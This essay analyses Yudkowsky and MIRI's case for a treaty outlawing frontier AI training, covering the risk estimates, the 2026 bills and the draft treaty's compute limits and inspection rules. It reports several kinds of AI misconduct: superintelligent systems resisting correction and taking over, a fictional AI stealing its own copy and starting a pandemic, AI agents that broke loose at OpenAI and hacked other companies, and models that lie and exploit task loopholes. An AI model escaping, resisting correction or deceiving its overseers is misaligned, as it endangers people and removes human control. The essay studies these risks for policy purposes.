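# Yudkowsky and MIRI's case for outlawing frontier AI development by treaty

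## What Yudkowsky and MIRI want made illegal

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American decision theorist and a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies the dangers of very capable AI. Yudkowsky, MIRI and its president, Nate Soares, want governments to outlaw the training of AI systems above a set scale worldwide, under a treaty that states would enforce militarily if necessary. Yudkowsky (2023) presented this demand to a general audience in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, an essay for Time magazine. Yudkowsky and Soares argued for it in a 2025 book and published draft treaty text on the book's website.

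Yudkowsky has worked on the problem since 2001 and has considerably influenced the companies he now wants to stop. According to Transformer's *Book Review*, he introduced Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two founders of the AI company DeepMind, to their first major backer. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, once said that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else." AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. By April 2022 Yudkowsky had largely given up on a technical solution. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) describes a post from that month, ostensibly an April Fool's joke, in which he announced "death with dignity" as MIRI's new strategy.

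### Superintelligence, training runs and chips

Superintelligence means AI much more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. *The Problem* (Bensinger et al., 2025), MIRI's introduction to the subject, includes economic, scientific and military abilities in this definition. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* (2025) instead defines an AI as superintelligent if it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. MIRI's researchers believe that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, and that an unaligned one would kill everyone.

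Developers create a modern AI model by writing a fairly small program that repeatedly adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers inside the model until the model performs well. This computation is called a training run, a term that also covers later rounds of adjustment such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Engineers measure its size in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations. The work runs on specialized AI chips, often called GPUs. One common chip, Nvidia's H100, performs 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, or about 86 billion billion a day at full speed.

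Chips matter to the proposal because governments can find them. Yudkowsky and Soares explain in *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, on the book's website, that an H100 chip costs around $30,000 and draws about as much power as an average American home. The largest datacenters hold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, and training a leading model occupies them for months. These datacenters use as much electricity as a small city and are visible from orbit. The supply chain is also narrow. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes a machine that TSMC needs.

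### The 2023 essay

In March 2023, soon after OpenAI released its model GPT-4, a nonprofit called the Future of Life Institute organized an open letter whose signatories asked every AI lab to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yudkowsky did not sign. He wrote in Time on March 29 that the pause would be better than nothing and that he respected the people who had signed, but that they understated the danger and asked for too little. The field had taken more than sixty years to get from its first ideas to GPT-4, and he thought making superintelligence safe "could very reasonably take at least half that long."

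His own demands were these:

- An indefinite, worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries.
- The closure of all large GPU clusters and an end to the large training runs already under way.
- A ceiling on the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system, which governments would lower over the years.
- Immediate multinational agreements, so that the prohibited work does not simply move to another country.
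- Tracking of every GPU sold.
- Enforcement against countries outside the agreement, up to the destruction of a datacenter from the air.

The ceiling would fall over time because researchers keep finding more efficient algorithms. A given amount of computing power therefore yields a more capable model each year, and a fixed ceiling would allow increasingly dangerous systems. Yudkowsky put no number on "large," leaving the limit to be set later. He considered one exemption, for AIs trained only on problems in biology and biotechnology, not on text from the internet, and not to the point where they could talk or plan. He said he would drop it at once if it complicated matters.

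He did not think any of this would happen. Two days after publication, he wrote in a clarification that he had spent twenty years trying to create other options and that he expected everyone to die.

### The airstrike sentence and the nuclear sentence

Two sentences in the essay have drawn more comment than the rest of it combined. In the first, Yudkowsky told governments to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." States would carry out the strike, with a moratorium already in force, after intelligence services found a country outside it building a GPU cluster. In the second, he wanted diplomats to make explicit that nuclear-armed allies would "run some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk of large training runs.

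Opponents soon shortened this to a call for "bombing datacenters" or "nuking datacenters." Yudkowsky (2026), in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, calls both quotations fabricated. He is plainly right about the second. The nuclear risk he had in mind was retaliation by the country whose datacenter the allies had hit with conventional weapons, and in his 2023 clarification he endorsed the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. "Bombing datacenters" is less clearly fabricated, since an airstrike is a bombing. But the phrase is misleading because it omits that states would carry out the strike to enforce a treaty, and a reader may well picture a lone attacker with a truck bomb instead.

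Some critics object to what he did write. In a podcast debate, Shapira (2026), *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?*, Liron Shapira recalls that the investor Marc Andreessen read the passage as a call for violence in 2023, and again in the spring of 2026 after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house. Shapira's guest, the software engineer John Alioto, complained that Yudkowsky had made no allowance for allies, for the people who work inside datacenters, or for the consequences of hitting a datacenter under the Kremlin. Shapira answered that strictly enforcing any law eventually means using force against someone who keeps defying it, and that nobody calls the law itself a call for violence. But he described the target as a country that breaks a treaty, and Alioto said this misstated Yudkowsky's position. The text supports Alioto on that point, because Yudkowsky wrote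 of "a country outside the agreement," which would not be breaking a treaty it had never joined.

Yudkowsky acknowledged in 2023 that most international agreements bind only the states that sign them, and that an alliance that announces it will strike a non-signatory is doing something extraordinary. His precedent was Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi reactor. This is a weak precedent for striking a nuclear-armed state that hasn't signed the treaty, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with and was a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, while Israel was not. A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* objected that states had sometimes used force to slow the spread of nuclear weapons, but had never signed a treaty to bomb anyone they suspected of having a reactor.

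Yudkowsky has given two reasons for writing the sentence. The first, which he gave the day after publication, was to be honest about the policy's potential harms. He argued that laws and treaties rest on force, and that an author who hides this denies opponents the chance to argue that the harms are too great. The second is deterrence. If the allies would strike, he argues, a country like Russia needs to know beforehand, because wars start when one side misjudges what the other will fight over. He thinks this would hold even if the datacenter were harmless, as long as the allies believed it was dangerous. In 2026 he considered the case of North Korea, which has perhaps 50 nuclear weapons. He argued that if it stole chips and built an unmonitored datacenter, the United States and China should tell it to shut the datacenter down or they would destroy it with conventional weapons. He doubts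 that North Korea would respond with a nuclear strike, but he would accept the risk.

The deterrence argument is sound as far as it goes, but it assumes the allies are right to be so frightened. Critics less often quote the more demanding half of the nuclear sentence, in which Yudkowsky wanted the prevention of AI extinction ranked as "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange." A nuclear war would probably leave survivors, so someone who thinks a large training run is likely to end all human life can accept that ranking. It is much harder to accept for someone who puts the danger at one in a hundred, particularly for a single datacenter that may never produce a superintelligence.

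### What the book added

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on September 16, 2025. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reports that the book was an immediate bestseller and that Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy in Congress the following January. The title means that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. It gives no date and leaves open whether anyone will build one. Reason's hostile review, *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, wrongly says Yudkowsky and Soares believe that AI research will inevitably produce such machines, but their whole policy depends on this being avoidable. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in his friendlier *Book Review*, accepts the title's claim but would put "probably" before "dies."

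Yudkowsky's essay called for closing the large clusters. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) would instead gather all the computing power that could train or run more powerful AIs into places where observers from several treaty powers can watch it. This is milder than the essay, because supervised chips could go on running existing, weaker models. But the book is also stricter, because it would ban research that makes AI more capable or cheaper to train. It keeps the essay's enforcement clause and adds cyberattacks and sabotage to conventional airstrikes.

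The book also proposes a limit on chips. Because nobody knows how much computing power is dangerous, it would set the threshold low, "at the level of eight of the most advanced GPUs from 2024." Owning more than eight would be legal only under monitoring by the international authority, so keeping nine unmonitored in a garage would be a crime. On the website, *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own* restates the limit as eight H100s and puts the price of nine at $270,000 or more, well beyond what a hobbyist spends. The treaty drafters later settled on 16 H100-equivalents (an H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one such chip), which they point out in a note to the draft is twice the book's figure.

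Both numbers are tiny compared with current practice. A run that keeps 100,000 chips busy for 100 days would take eight of the same chips about 3,400 years. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a critical review, makes the same contrast and reports that more mainstream AI safety organizations consider Yudkowsky and Soares's program impossible to implement, and ruinous for the world economy if it were implemented. Yudkowsky and Soares defend the margin by arguing that a limit set too low would deprive a few people of interesting projects, while one set too high would lead to everyone's death. They also expect better algorithms to keep reducing the number of chips a dangerous project needs. Comparing the two errors is a reasonable way to choose a number if one already accepts the danger, but it gives no independent reason to believe in the danger. Mowshowitz at first thought a limit that ruled out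 nine GPUs sounded insane, but came to see the exact figure as open to negotiation. He still does not endorse the ban itself, and wants governments to build the capacity to agree on one and enforce it, in case they need it.

### Pause, license, national ban, worldwide ban

People who argue about "stopping AI" often mean different things by it. Some mean a pause, which does not require a permanent law. The 2023 letter was a request for labs to stop for a fixed time and then carry on. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, favors a pause by one leading lab, which would halt its work on capabilities, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume training if its rivals do not follow. The blogger Scott Alexander supports a global pause but has criticized campaigners who concentrate on getting labs to stop unilaterally, as Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes in his rebuttal,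 *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*.

Licensing is permanent, but it leaves frontier development legal for those who qualify. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) outlines such a regime, with risk assessments and official approval in advance, reports on datacenter use, and a further check before release. An international agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would monitor the national systems. Regulators would have to distinguish safe training runs from dangerous ones. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that anyone can do this near the frontier, so they would refuse everyone a license.

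A national ban stops the work only inside one country's borders. When politicians asked Yudkowsky about their proposal to halt new American datacenters until regulation was in place, he replied that a superintelligence could kill them just as easily from a datacenter abroad. The politicians later added a ban on GPU exports to countries without similar rules. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, the advocacy group ControlAI, which wants superintelligence prohibited, rejects a datacenter ban for much the same reason. It adds that existing datacenters would keep running and that the United States would weaken itself.

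Yudkowsky and MIRI want a worldwide ban that does not depend on every government's consent. Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that a plan requiring all countries to sign voluntarily would be impossible, but that a coalition willing to act against holdouts might be enough. The ban would also cover more than superintelligence itself. Yudkowsky and Soares write on the book's website that, because nobody knows where the critical thresholds lie, preventing superintelligence for decades "essentially amounts to stopping AI research and development entirely."

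## The argument for a worldwide ban, premise by premise

Yudkowsky, Soares and MIRI have argued for the ban in an essay, a book and a technical report, none of which lays the case out as a formal argument. It rests on five premises:

1. If anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, it will kill everyone.
2. Nobody can tell in advance at what scale of training the danger begins, so the legal limit must be low and must come early.
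3. A ban in only some countries fails, because a superintelligence in any country endangers people in all of them.
4. The case does not need near-certainty. A 10% risk of extinction would justify a ban.
5. Governments would agree to a ban once they understood the danger.

MIRI's researchers use the fourth premise to persuade people who think the first is stated too confidently. The fifth doesn't affect whether a ban would be good, but if it is false, campaigning for a treaty is probably wasted effort.

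### Superintelligence would kill everyone

Engineers cannot interpret the numbers that a training run produces, so nobody can write a goal into a model directly. Developers reward the behavior they want and hope the model acquires a matching goal. Bensinger and colleagues distinguish two problems. Outer alignment means choosing a goal that would still be safe if a system far more capable than its makers pursued it. Inner alignment means getting any chosen goal into the system at all, which they consider the more basic problem. In their example, natural selection favored only the spread of genes, yet it gave people a taste for sugar and fat, which served them well until they invented junk food.

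A wrong goal would matter less if people could correct it later, but Bensinger and colleagues expect a superintelligence to resist correction. It would do so because resisting helps it reach its goal, not out of emotion, just as the chess program Stockfish defends its pieces because that helps it win. A system pursuing almost any goal is more likely to succeed if it keeps running, keeps the same goal and controls more resources, and humans could interfere with all three. Developers make today's models behave by finding faults and training them away, but some faults would first appear in a system strong enough to take over, and developers would then have no second try.

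Kraus thinks this case leaves three questions open. One is how hard alignment is. Yudkowsky and Soares argue from comparisons with evolution, space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security. Kraus points out that evolution had no engineer who could pause it, run tests and make changes, and that today's AI grew out of fairly harmless chat assistants, whereas nuclear weapons grew out of explosives. Another is whether a misaligned AI would win. Their book imagines Sable, an AI that steals a copy of itself, gets into biology laboratories and starts a pandemic. Better security at AI companies and laboratories would make each step harder, and cheap, simple models could read everything a stronger one writes.

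Kraus's last question is what will happen before anyone builds a superintelligence. Sable can prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, yet its developers do no real safety testing and nobody suspects an AI of causing the pandemic. Kraus found this implausible. In a September 2026 post on the book's first anniversary, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien recount that AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI that May and began hacking other companies in July. OpenAI disclosed this only at the end of July, and in August outsiders learned that it was worse than the first announcements implied.

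These events support both sides. They undermine any assurance that developers would promptly notice and contain a runaway system. But they also served as a warning, and people survived them. Each further warning of this kind makes the outcome depend less on a single try.

Warnings from weaker AI systems are useful to the extent that their lessons carry over to stronger ones. Yudkowsky and Soares compare relying on those lessons to sending a spacecraft to Mars after testing it only on Earth. In the discussion of *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, a commenter replied that a machine built in America usually works in Australia too. Neither comparison establishes whether lessons about AI will carry over. Kraus objects that Yudkowsky and Soares never make clear why they expect a clean break between AIs too weak to kill everyone and AIs strong enough to do it. If capabilities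 grow smoothly, developers will have many moderately dangerous systems to learn from.

Kraus thinks the best reason for optimism is that AI could do much of the alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI clever enough to solve alignment would be too dangerous to trust, and that humans cannot tell which proposed solutions are right. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on MIRI's technical governance team, would stop development before AI can automate AI research at all, because the same ability could produce a superintelligence within months or a few years. Scher and colleagues add that companies have not solved much easier problems. Users can still persuade models to ignore their restrictions, and models still lie and exploit loopholes in their tasks.

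The better of these replies is that checking is difficult. Mathematicians can trust an AI's proof that nobody fully understands, because a computer can verify every step. Nobody has a comparable test for whether a system will still behave well once it is able to take over. But this does not show that automated research must fail, since people can often check part of a result or have several systems look for each other's mistakes. The danger is serious and nobody has shown how to remove it, but the evidence does not support the words "will kill everyone" in the first premise.

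### The line must come early

Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. They would set the limit below the amount used to train models already in public use. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times as much computation as they would allow. Their limit is a safety margin rather than an estimate of where the danger begins, and the margin is wide because algorithms will keep improving before a treaty takes effect.

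Governments could wait for more evidence, which would allow a narrower ban and bring more public support, but only if they can still stop AI development when the warning comes. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes a pact along these lines, with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Scher and colleagues think stopping is getting harder, because the longer a treaty takes, the more likely it is that chips spread, the supply chain becomes less concentrated and AI speeds up its own development. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, expects AI to greatly accelerate AI research in 2027 and thinks superintelligence could arrive around early 2028 if nobody slows it down. Governments are slow by comparison. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took twenty months just to enter into force after it opened for signature in 1968.

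If Jurkovic is anywhere near right, waiting for clearer evidence before negotiating is a bad plan. It doesn't follow that governments must ban training now. They could first agree on inspections, locate the chips and settle the terms of a halt, and leave the halt for later, which is roughly what Mowshowitz recommends.

Others who share MIRI's fears want a slower approach to superintelligence rather than a halt far below the present frontier. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario and set of recommendations, humanity delays superintelligence until 2040, makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. The two camps also debate how a ban would ever end. A commenter on *New report*, the forum post about MIRI's proposal, defended MIRI by arguing that the treaty creates an international body that can change the rules, and that a world able to choose a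 gradual approach today could still choose one after a halt. The commenter granted that politics might shift in the meantime. Over thirty years it almost certainly would, and the government deciding how to leave the treaty might not be the one that signed it.

### A partial ban fails

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did nothing about other countries, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years.

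Both figures measure the time needed to reach today's frontier. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that superintelligence is an unknown distance beyond that, so a partial ban could delay it considerably longer than they suggest. Followers also learn from leaders, by studying their products and hiring their staff, and would probably advance more slowly with nobody ahead of them. A couple of years might be an underestimate if both leading countries had stopped and were trying to keep the necessary chips from everyone else.

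Still, a weaker form of the premise holds. A partial ban would delay the danger without removing it, and it may leave the frontier to the least cautious companies and countries, since those most worried about the risk are the most likely to comply. In response, MIRI proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that offers other states security guarantees and access to AI for permitted uses, and pressures those that refuse to join with sanctions. However, this premise depends on the first. Someone who expects that a misaligned system could be contained will worry less about a small laboratory abroad than about losing a technological lead to a rival.

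### A 10% risk would be enough

Estimates of the danger vary widely. According to Kraus, Yudkowsky once told a New York Times columnist that the columnist had a 99.5% chance of dying because of AI. Bensinger and colleagues report that MIRI's research leaders put the risk of extinction above 90% if governments do not respond aggressively. Gioino (2026) reports in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* that Soares gives better than even odds that humanity has less than ten years left. Scher and colleagues instead argue from 10%, which they say many experts accept. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of researchers at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at everything. Most of those surveyed put the chance below 10%.

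A 10% risk of extinction means 830 million expected deaths among the 8.3 billion people alive, before counting anyone not yet born. This alone doesn't justify a ban, because a ban might remove only part of the risk and would have downsides of its own. If *p* is the risk without a ban, *s* the share of it that the ban removes, *N* the world's population, and *B* the expected number of lives lost because of the ban, then, judged by lives alone, the ban is worthwhile when *p* × *s* × *N* is greater than *B*. The break-even risk is therefore *B* / (*s* × *N*).

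During a twenty-year ban, about 60 million people would die each year, and more advanced AI might have prevented some of those deaths. The last three columns show how high the risk must be for the ban to save more lives than are lost by delaying AI.

| Share of deaths that better AI would prevent | Lives lost to the ban over 20 years | Ban removes all the risk | Ban removes half | Ban removes a tenth |
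|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12 million | 0.14% | 0.29% | 1.4% |
| 10% | 120 million | 1.4% | 2.9% | 14% |
| 50% | 600 million | 7.2% | 14% | 72% |

A 10% risk justifies the ban in six of the nine cases. It doesn't when the ban does little to reduce the risk and the lost benefits are more than small, or when the ban only halves the risk and the lost benefits are huge. If enforcement brought a 2% chance of a nuclear war that killed two billion people, it would add 40 million expected deaths and, for a ban that halves the risk, raise the break-even point by about one percentage point. Counting years of life instead of deaths would strengthen the case for the ban, because most people who die in a given year are old. Counting future generations would strengthen it far more, unless the ban itself led to lasting tyranny. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that risk but consider it smaller under a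 ban than on the present path.

For AI that falls short of superintelligence, the first two rows seem more plausible than the third. Microsoft AI reported in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) that its diagnostic system was right in 83% of very hard simulated cases, against 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. Insilico Medicine announced in September that it had dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial of a lung drug found with AI. Such tools could do a great deal of good, but the treaty is meant to preserve existing safe uses of AI, so the loss is the extra benefit that better models would have brought. Clinical trials also take years, however quickly an AI finds the drug. Someone who expects a safe superintelligence to cure most diseases has reason to use the third row, and would find a 10% risk much less decisive.

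The share of risk a ban would remove is harder to judge and matters just as much. A twenty-year ban that ended with alignment still unsolved would mostly have postponed the danger. MIRI's case therefore depends on people making progress on alignment during the ban, while much of the research that might help is illegal.

The table suggests that even a 1% risk is enough to justify a ban if the lost benefits are small and the ban works reasonably well. The answer at 1% is therefore less obvious than it seemed to one reader of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, who commented that almost everyone would call Yudkowsky's proposals deranged at that risk, while everyone would want to outlaw thinking machines at 50% or more.

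Scher and colleagues also argue from consistency. Governments impose strict rules on nuclear power and other industries to prevent accidents that are hundreds of times less likely than an AI catastrophe and would kill millions of times fewer people. The comparison is fair, and it makes indifference to a 10% risk very hard to defend. But governments license nuclear power stations rather than ban them. To justify a ban, MIRI must rely on part of its first premise, that no regulator would know how to make a superintelligence safe.

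### Governments would agree

Yudkowsky and Soares concede in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on their book's website, that world leaders may never believe in the danger. But they think that if leaders do, a ban is realistic, with monitoring and enforcement for the few who refuse. They cite the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as precedents. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the race as a coordination problem of a kind states already know how to solve, because nobody gains from a machine that goes rogue but nobody wants to fall behind.

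The record of such agreements is mixed. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The Soviet Union joined the ban on biological weapons and then ran a secret program, Biopreparat, that employed tens of thousands of people until the early 1990s. Ukraine gave up the nuclear warheads on its territory after Russia, the United States and Britain promised in 1994 to respect its borders, but Russia later invaded, and neither the United States nor Britain went to war over it.

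Not all of this counts against MIRI. North Korea was very determined and still needed 21 years, and MIRI wants a delay of about that length. The biological weapons treaty has no inspection system, whereas Scher and colleagues make verification central to their proposed treaty. Ukraine is more troubling for MIRI, because the governments that made the promises were among those that would have to enforce an AI treaty, and a threat to strike a datacenter won't deter anyone who expects the allies to back down.

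Nuclear weapons and AI also differ in what each side hopes to gain. During the Cold War, American and Soviet leaders both expected to lose a nuclear war, with or without a treaty. Miotti (2026), who runs ControlAI, sees AI the same way in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, writing that no country has an interest in building something that could wipe out humanity. He is right if leaders are nearly certain of disaster, but if they think it less likely, they may decide that the potential gains justify the risk.

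Suppose a leader could win the race if rivals stopped. Let *W* be the value of dominating the world and *D* the loss from extinction, each compared with a halt on both sides, and let *p* be the probability that cheating leads to extinction. The leader does better by cheating when (1 − *p*) × *W* > *p* × *D*, or equivalently when *p* is below *W* / (*W* + *D*). If the leader considers extinction five times as bad as dominance is good, cheating looks attractive at any risk under about 17%.

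This is a problem for the whole argument, because a 10% risk may be high enough to make a ban good for humanity but too low to make a particular government want to obey it. Inspections and credible punishment can give that government a reason to obey by making cheating less likely to succeed. Wagman argues that a pact does not require the United States and China to trust each other, as long as each is confident that the other is constrained. But both must first want the pact enough to accept inspectors, and experts agree less about the danger of AI than they did about what a hydrogen bomb would do.

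### The political response in 2026

Politicians took the idea of a ban far more seriously in 2026 than when Yudkowsky wrote his essay. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) connects new bills in the United States and Britain with growing fears that powerful systems will escape human control. This gives some support to the fifth premise, since alarming events did lead legislators to propose bans.

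In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill on September 8 to prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence. More than 70 members of both houses of Parliament then wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in support. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that the signatories included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, and that they wanted Burnham to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach.

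Two weeks later Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented an American bill, which would also pause advanced AI development and create a federal department for AI (ABC News, *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI*, 2026). *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would make it American policy to seek agreements against superintelligence everywhere. Congress has not passed it. On the day of the announcement, Miotti's *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) urged governments to act without waiting for another warning.

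World leaders also called for restraint at the United Nations that month. In *Statement*, a response from the Future of Life Institute, Aguirre (2026) welcomed their calls for pacing and coordination but wanted practical solutions. Pacing has attracted wider support than prohibition, including inside the industry. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter urging the American government to back international work on tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. In November, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the government have the power to block risky training, and that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next. He opposes a general pause.

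Amodei is an awkward case for the fifth premise. Scher and colleagues cite his estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong for human civilization. He evidently understands the argument, accepts a probability that MIRI considers sufficient, and still wants to keep building frontier AI. Governments might judge differently, since they don't sell AI models, but they also have rivals and economies to think about.

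Jurkovic wants a pause or aggressive pacing within six to twelve months but does not expect to get it through a treaty. He would focus on the AI companies and the state of California. He recommends lobbying Congress or the White House for it only if there is an incident roughly ten times as severe as the one in July, when OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

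## What the draft treaty forbids and whether it could be enforced

Even governments that accept the whole argument would need rules they could check inside a rival's datacenters. The draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has fifteen articles, and its drafters call its numerical limits guesses. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues published a revision that keeps those limits but changes who is in charge.

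### Limits on training

The rules depend on the size of the training run, and 10^24 FLOP is a trillion trillion operations.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No restriction |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | The developer reports it in advance and accepts monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. The separate limit on further training, or post-training, covers models that already exist. By mid-2025 developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had published the weights of many of them. Governments can't recall published weights, but they could forbid anyone from improving those models much.

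For a run in the middle band, a developer would hand over the training code and give officials supervised access to the data. Officials could also pause the run, according to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. The governing council could exempt larger runs for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars.

### Finding and watching the chips

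Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each government would have to find every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and bring it into a declared facility. Owners would keep their chips. A large datacenter could stay where it is, while a small company might have to move its machines to a shared site and use them remotely. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified that they had been destroyed.

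Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to a declared site, and a plant they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Countries outside the treaty would normally get neither the chips nor the machines for making them.

At the declared sites, inspectors would need to distinguish training a model from running a finished one, which is called inference. Training requires chips to exchange much more data than inference does, so slow cables between them can prevent training while allowing inference. Inspectors could also rerun some of the declared work elsewhere and compare the results. According to MIRI's summary of its 2026 workshop papers, Naci Cankaya showed that inspectors can reproduce a model's outputs exactly if they know the operator's hardware and software setup. Approximate matches had left room for an operator to hide other work. If inspectors can't tell what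 the chips are doing, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

### Why the ban extends to research

Sixteen H100s running at full speed perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second and would take about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Real training runs waste much of a chip's capacity, and at 40% utilization the same run would take about five years. Scher and colleagues also estimate two years, but they assume 50% utilization and 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the chip's speed. Anyone training on a single unregistered cluster would wait years to reach the prohibited level. The post-training limit is much easier to break in secret, because on Scher and colleagues' assumptions the cluster would reach 10^23 FLOP in about ten weeks.

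Better algorithms would undermine these limits even if nobody broke them. Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. After five years, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that takes 243 times (3^5) as much computation today. That is nearly four times what Rahman (2026) estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5 in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* To keep the same level of assurance, governments would have to reduce the largest cluster allowed without monitoring from 16 H100s to one in about two and a half years, and later start monitoring consumer computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong to try.

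The threefold figure is a historical average, and progress is sometimes much faster. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. The estimate dates from 2024, so the present rate may be different. If it were tenfold a year, a 10^24 FLOP training run two years from now would match a 10^26 FLOP run today.

The treaty restricts research into better training methods, faster AI chips and ways of spreading training across many sites. Officials would let some of this work continue under supervision and ban the rest, along with teaching or publishing it. The website's draft also restricts research into any kind of AI other than machine learning. Scher and colleagues would restrict only work that would bring superintelligence materially closer or make the agreement harder to verify, and they explicitly permit research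 on applications such as drug discovery. They also add a whitelist of the only techniques that monitored training runs could use.

Checking whether people are obeying a research ban is harder than counting chips. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) lists 28 possible methods, including search warrants and reviews of training code, but acknowledges that some are not ready and others may prove undesirable. Few people do this work, which makes a ban easier to verify. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. A large secret laboratory would probably attract attention, but a few people developing a new kind of AI on ordinary computers might not.

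In the forum discussion of MIRI's limits, a commenter thought 10^20 FLOP might be enough for superintelligence. One H100 can do that in little more than a day. The commenter concluded that a plan should not depend on preventing it. If that number is right, controlling chips would achieve very little, and only the research ban could delay the discovery of how to build superintelligence with so little computation.

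### Inspections, force and withdrawal

A government that suspects another of cheating would first ask for an explanation, which would be due within five days. It could then request a challenge inspection. The host country would have to open the site within 24 hours, but it could reject individual inspectors and would face at most 20 such inspections a year. If the council found a violation, it could demand that the country give up chips. It could also call for sanctions or recommend what Article XII calls "protective actions."

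Protective actions include hacking, seizing chips and destroying a datacenter by military force. A state must first try measures such as sanctions, except in an emergency. It must also limit harm to civilians, explain its purpose publicly and stop when the threat is over. It may not use the operation to take territory or change a government. However, any member can act on "credible evidence" without a vote, and the council reviews the action only afterwards.

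Article II broadens this power by requiring members to assume that any unauthorized run above the limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. A secret run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP, about half the size of DeepSeek-R1's, would therefore fall under Article XII. Force must be necessary and proportionate, which ought to rule out bombing a datacenter over such a run, but the state considering the attack would decide whether it met that requirement.

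A country may leave the treaty with a year's notice, during which it must give up or disable its large clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. It would remain subject to protective actions after leaving. The requirement to give up hardware is probably the least realistic provision, because a government that leaves in order to build powerful AI would want to keep its chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and note that sanctions failed to stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They suggest stronger measures that negotiators could add, such as kill switches that would let the United States and China disable each other's datacenters.

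### Who would decide

| | Website's draft treaty | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Council | 15 seats: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members | The United States and China at first, with room for others |
| Challenge inspections | A majority of the council must approve | Every council member must approve |
| Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Silence for 30 days counts as approval, though officials can extend the deadline | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve in writing |
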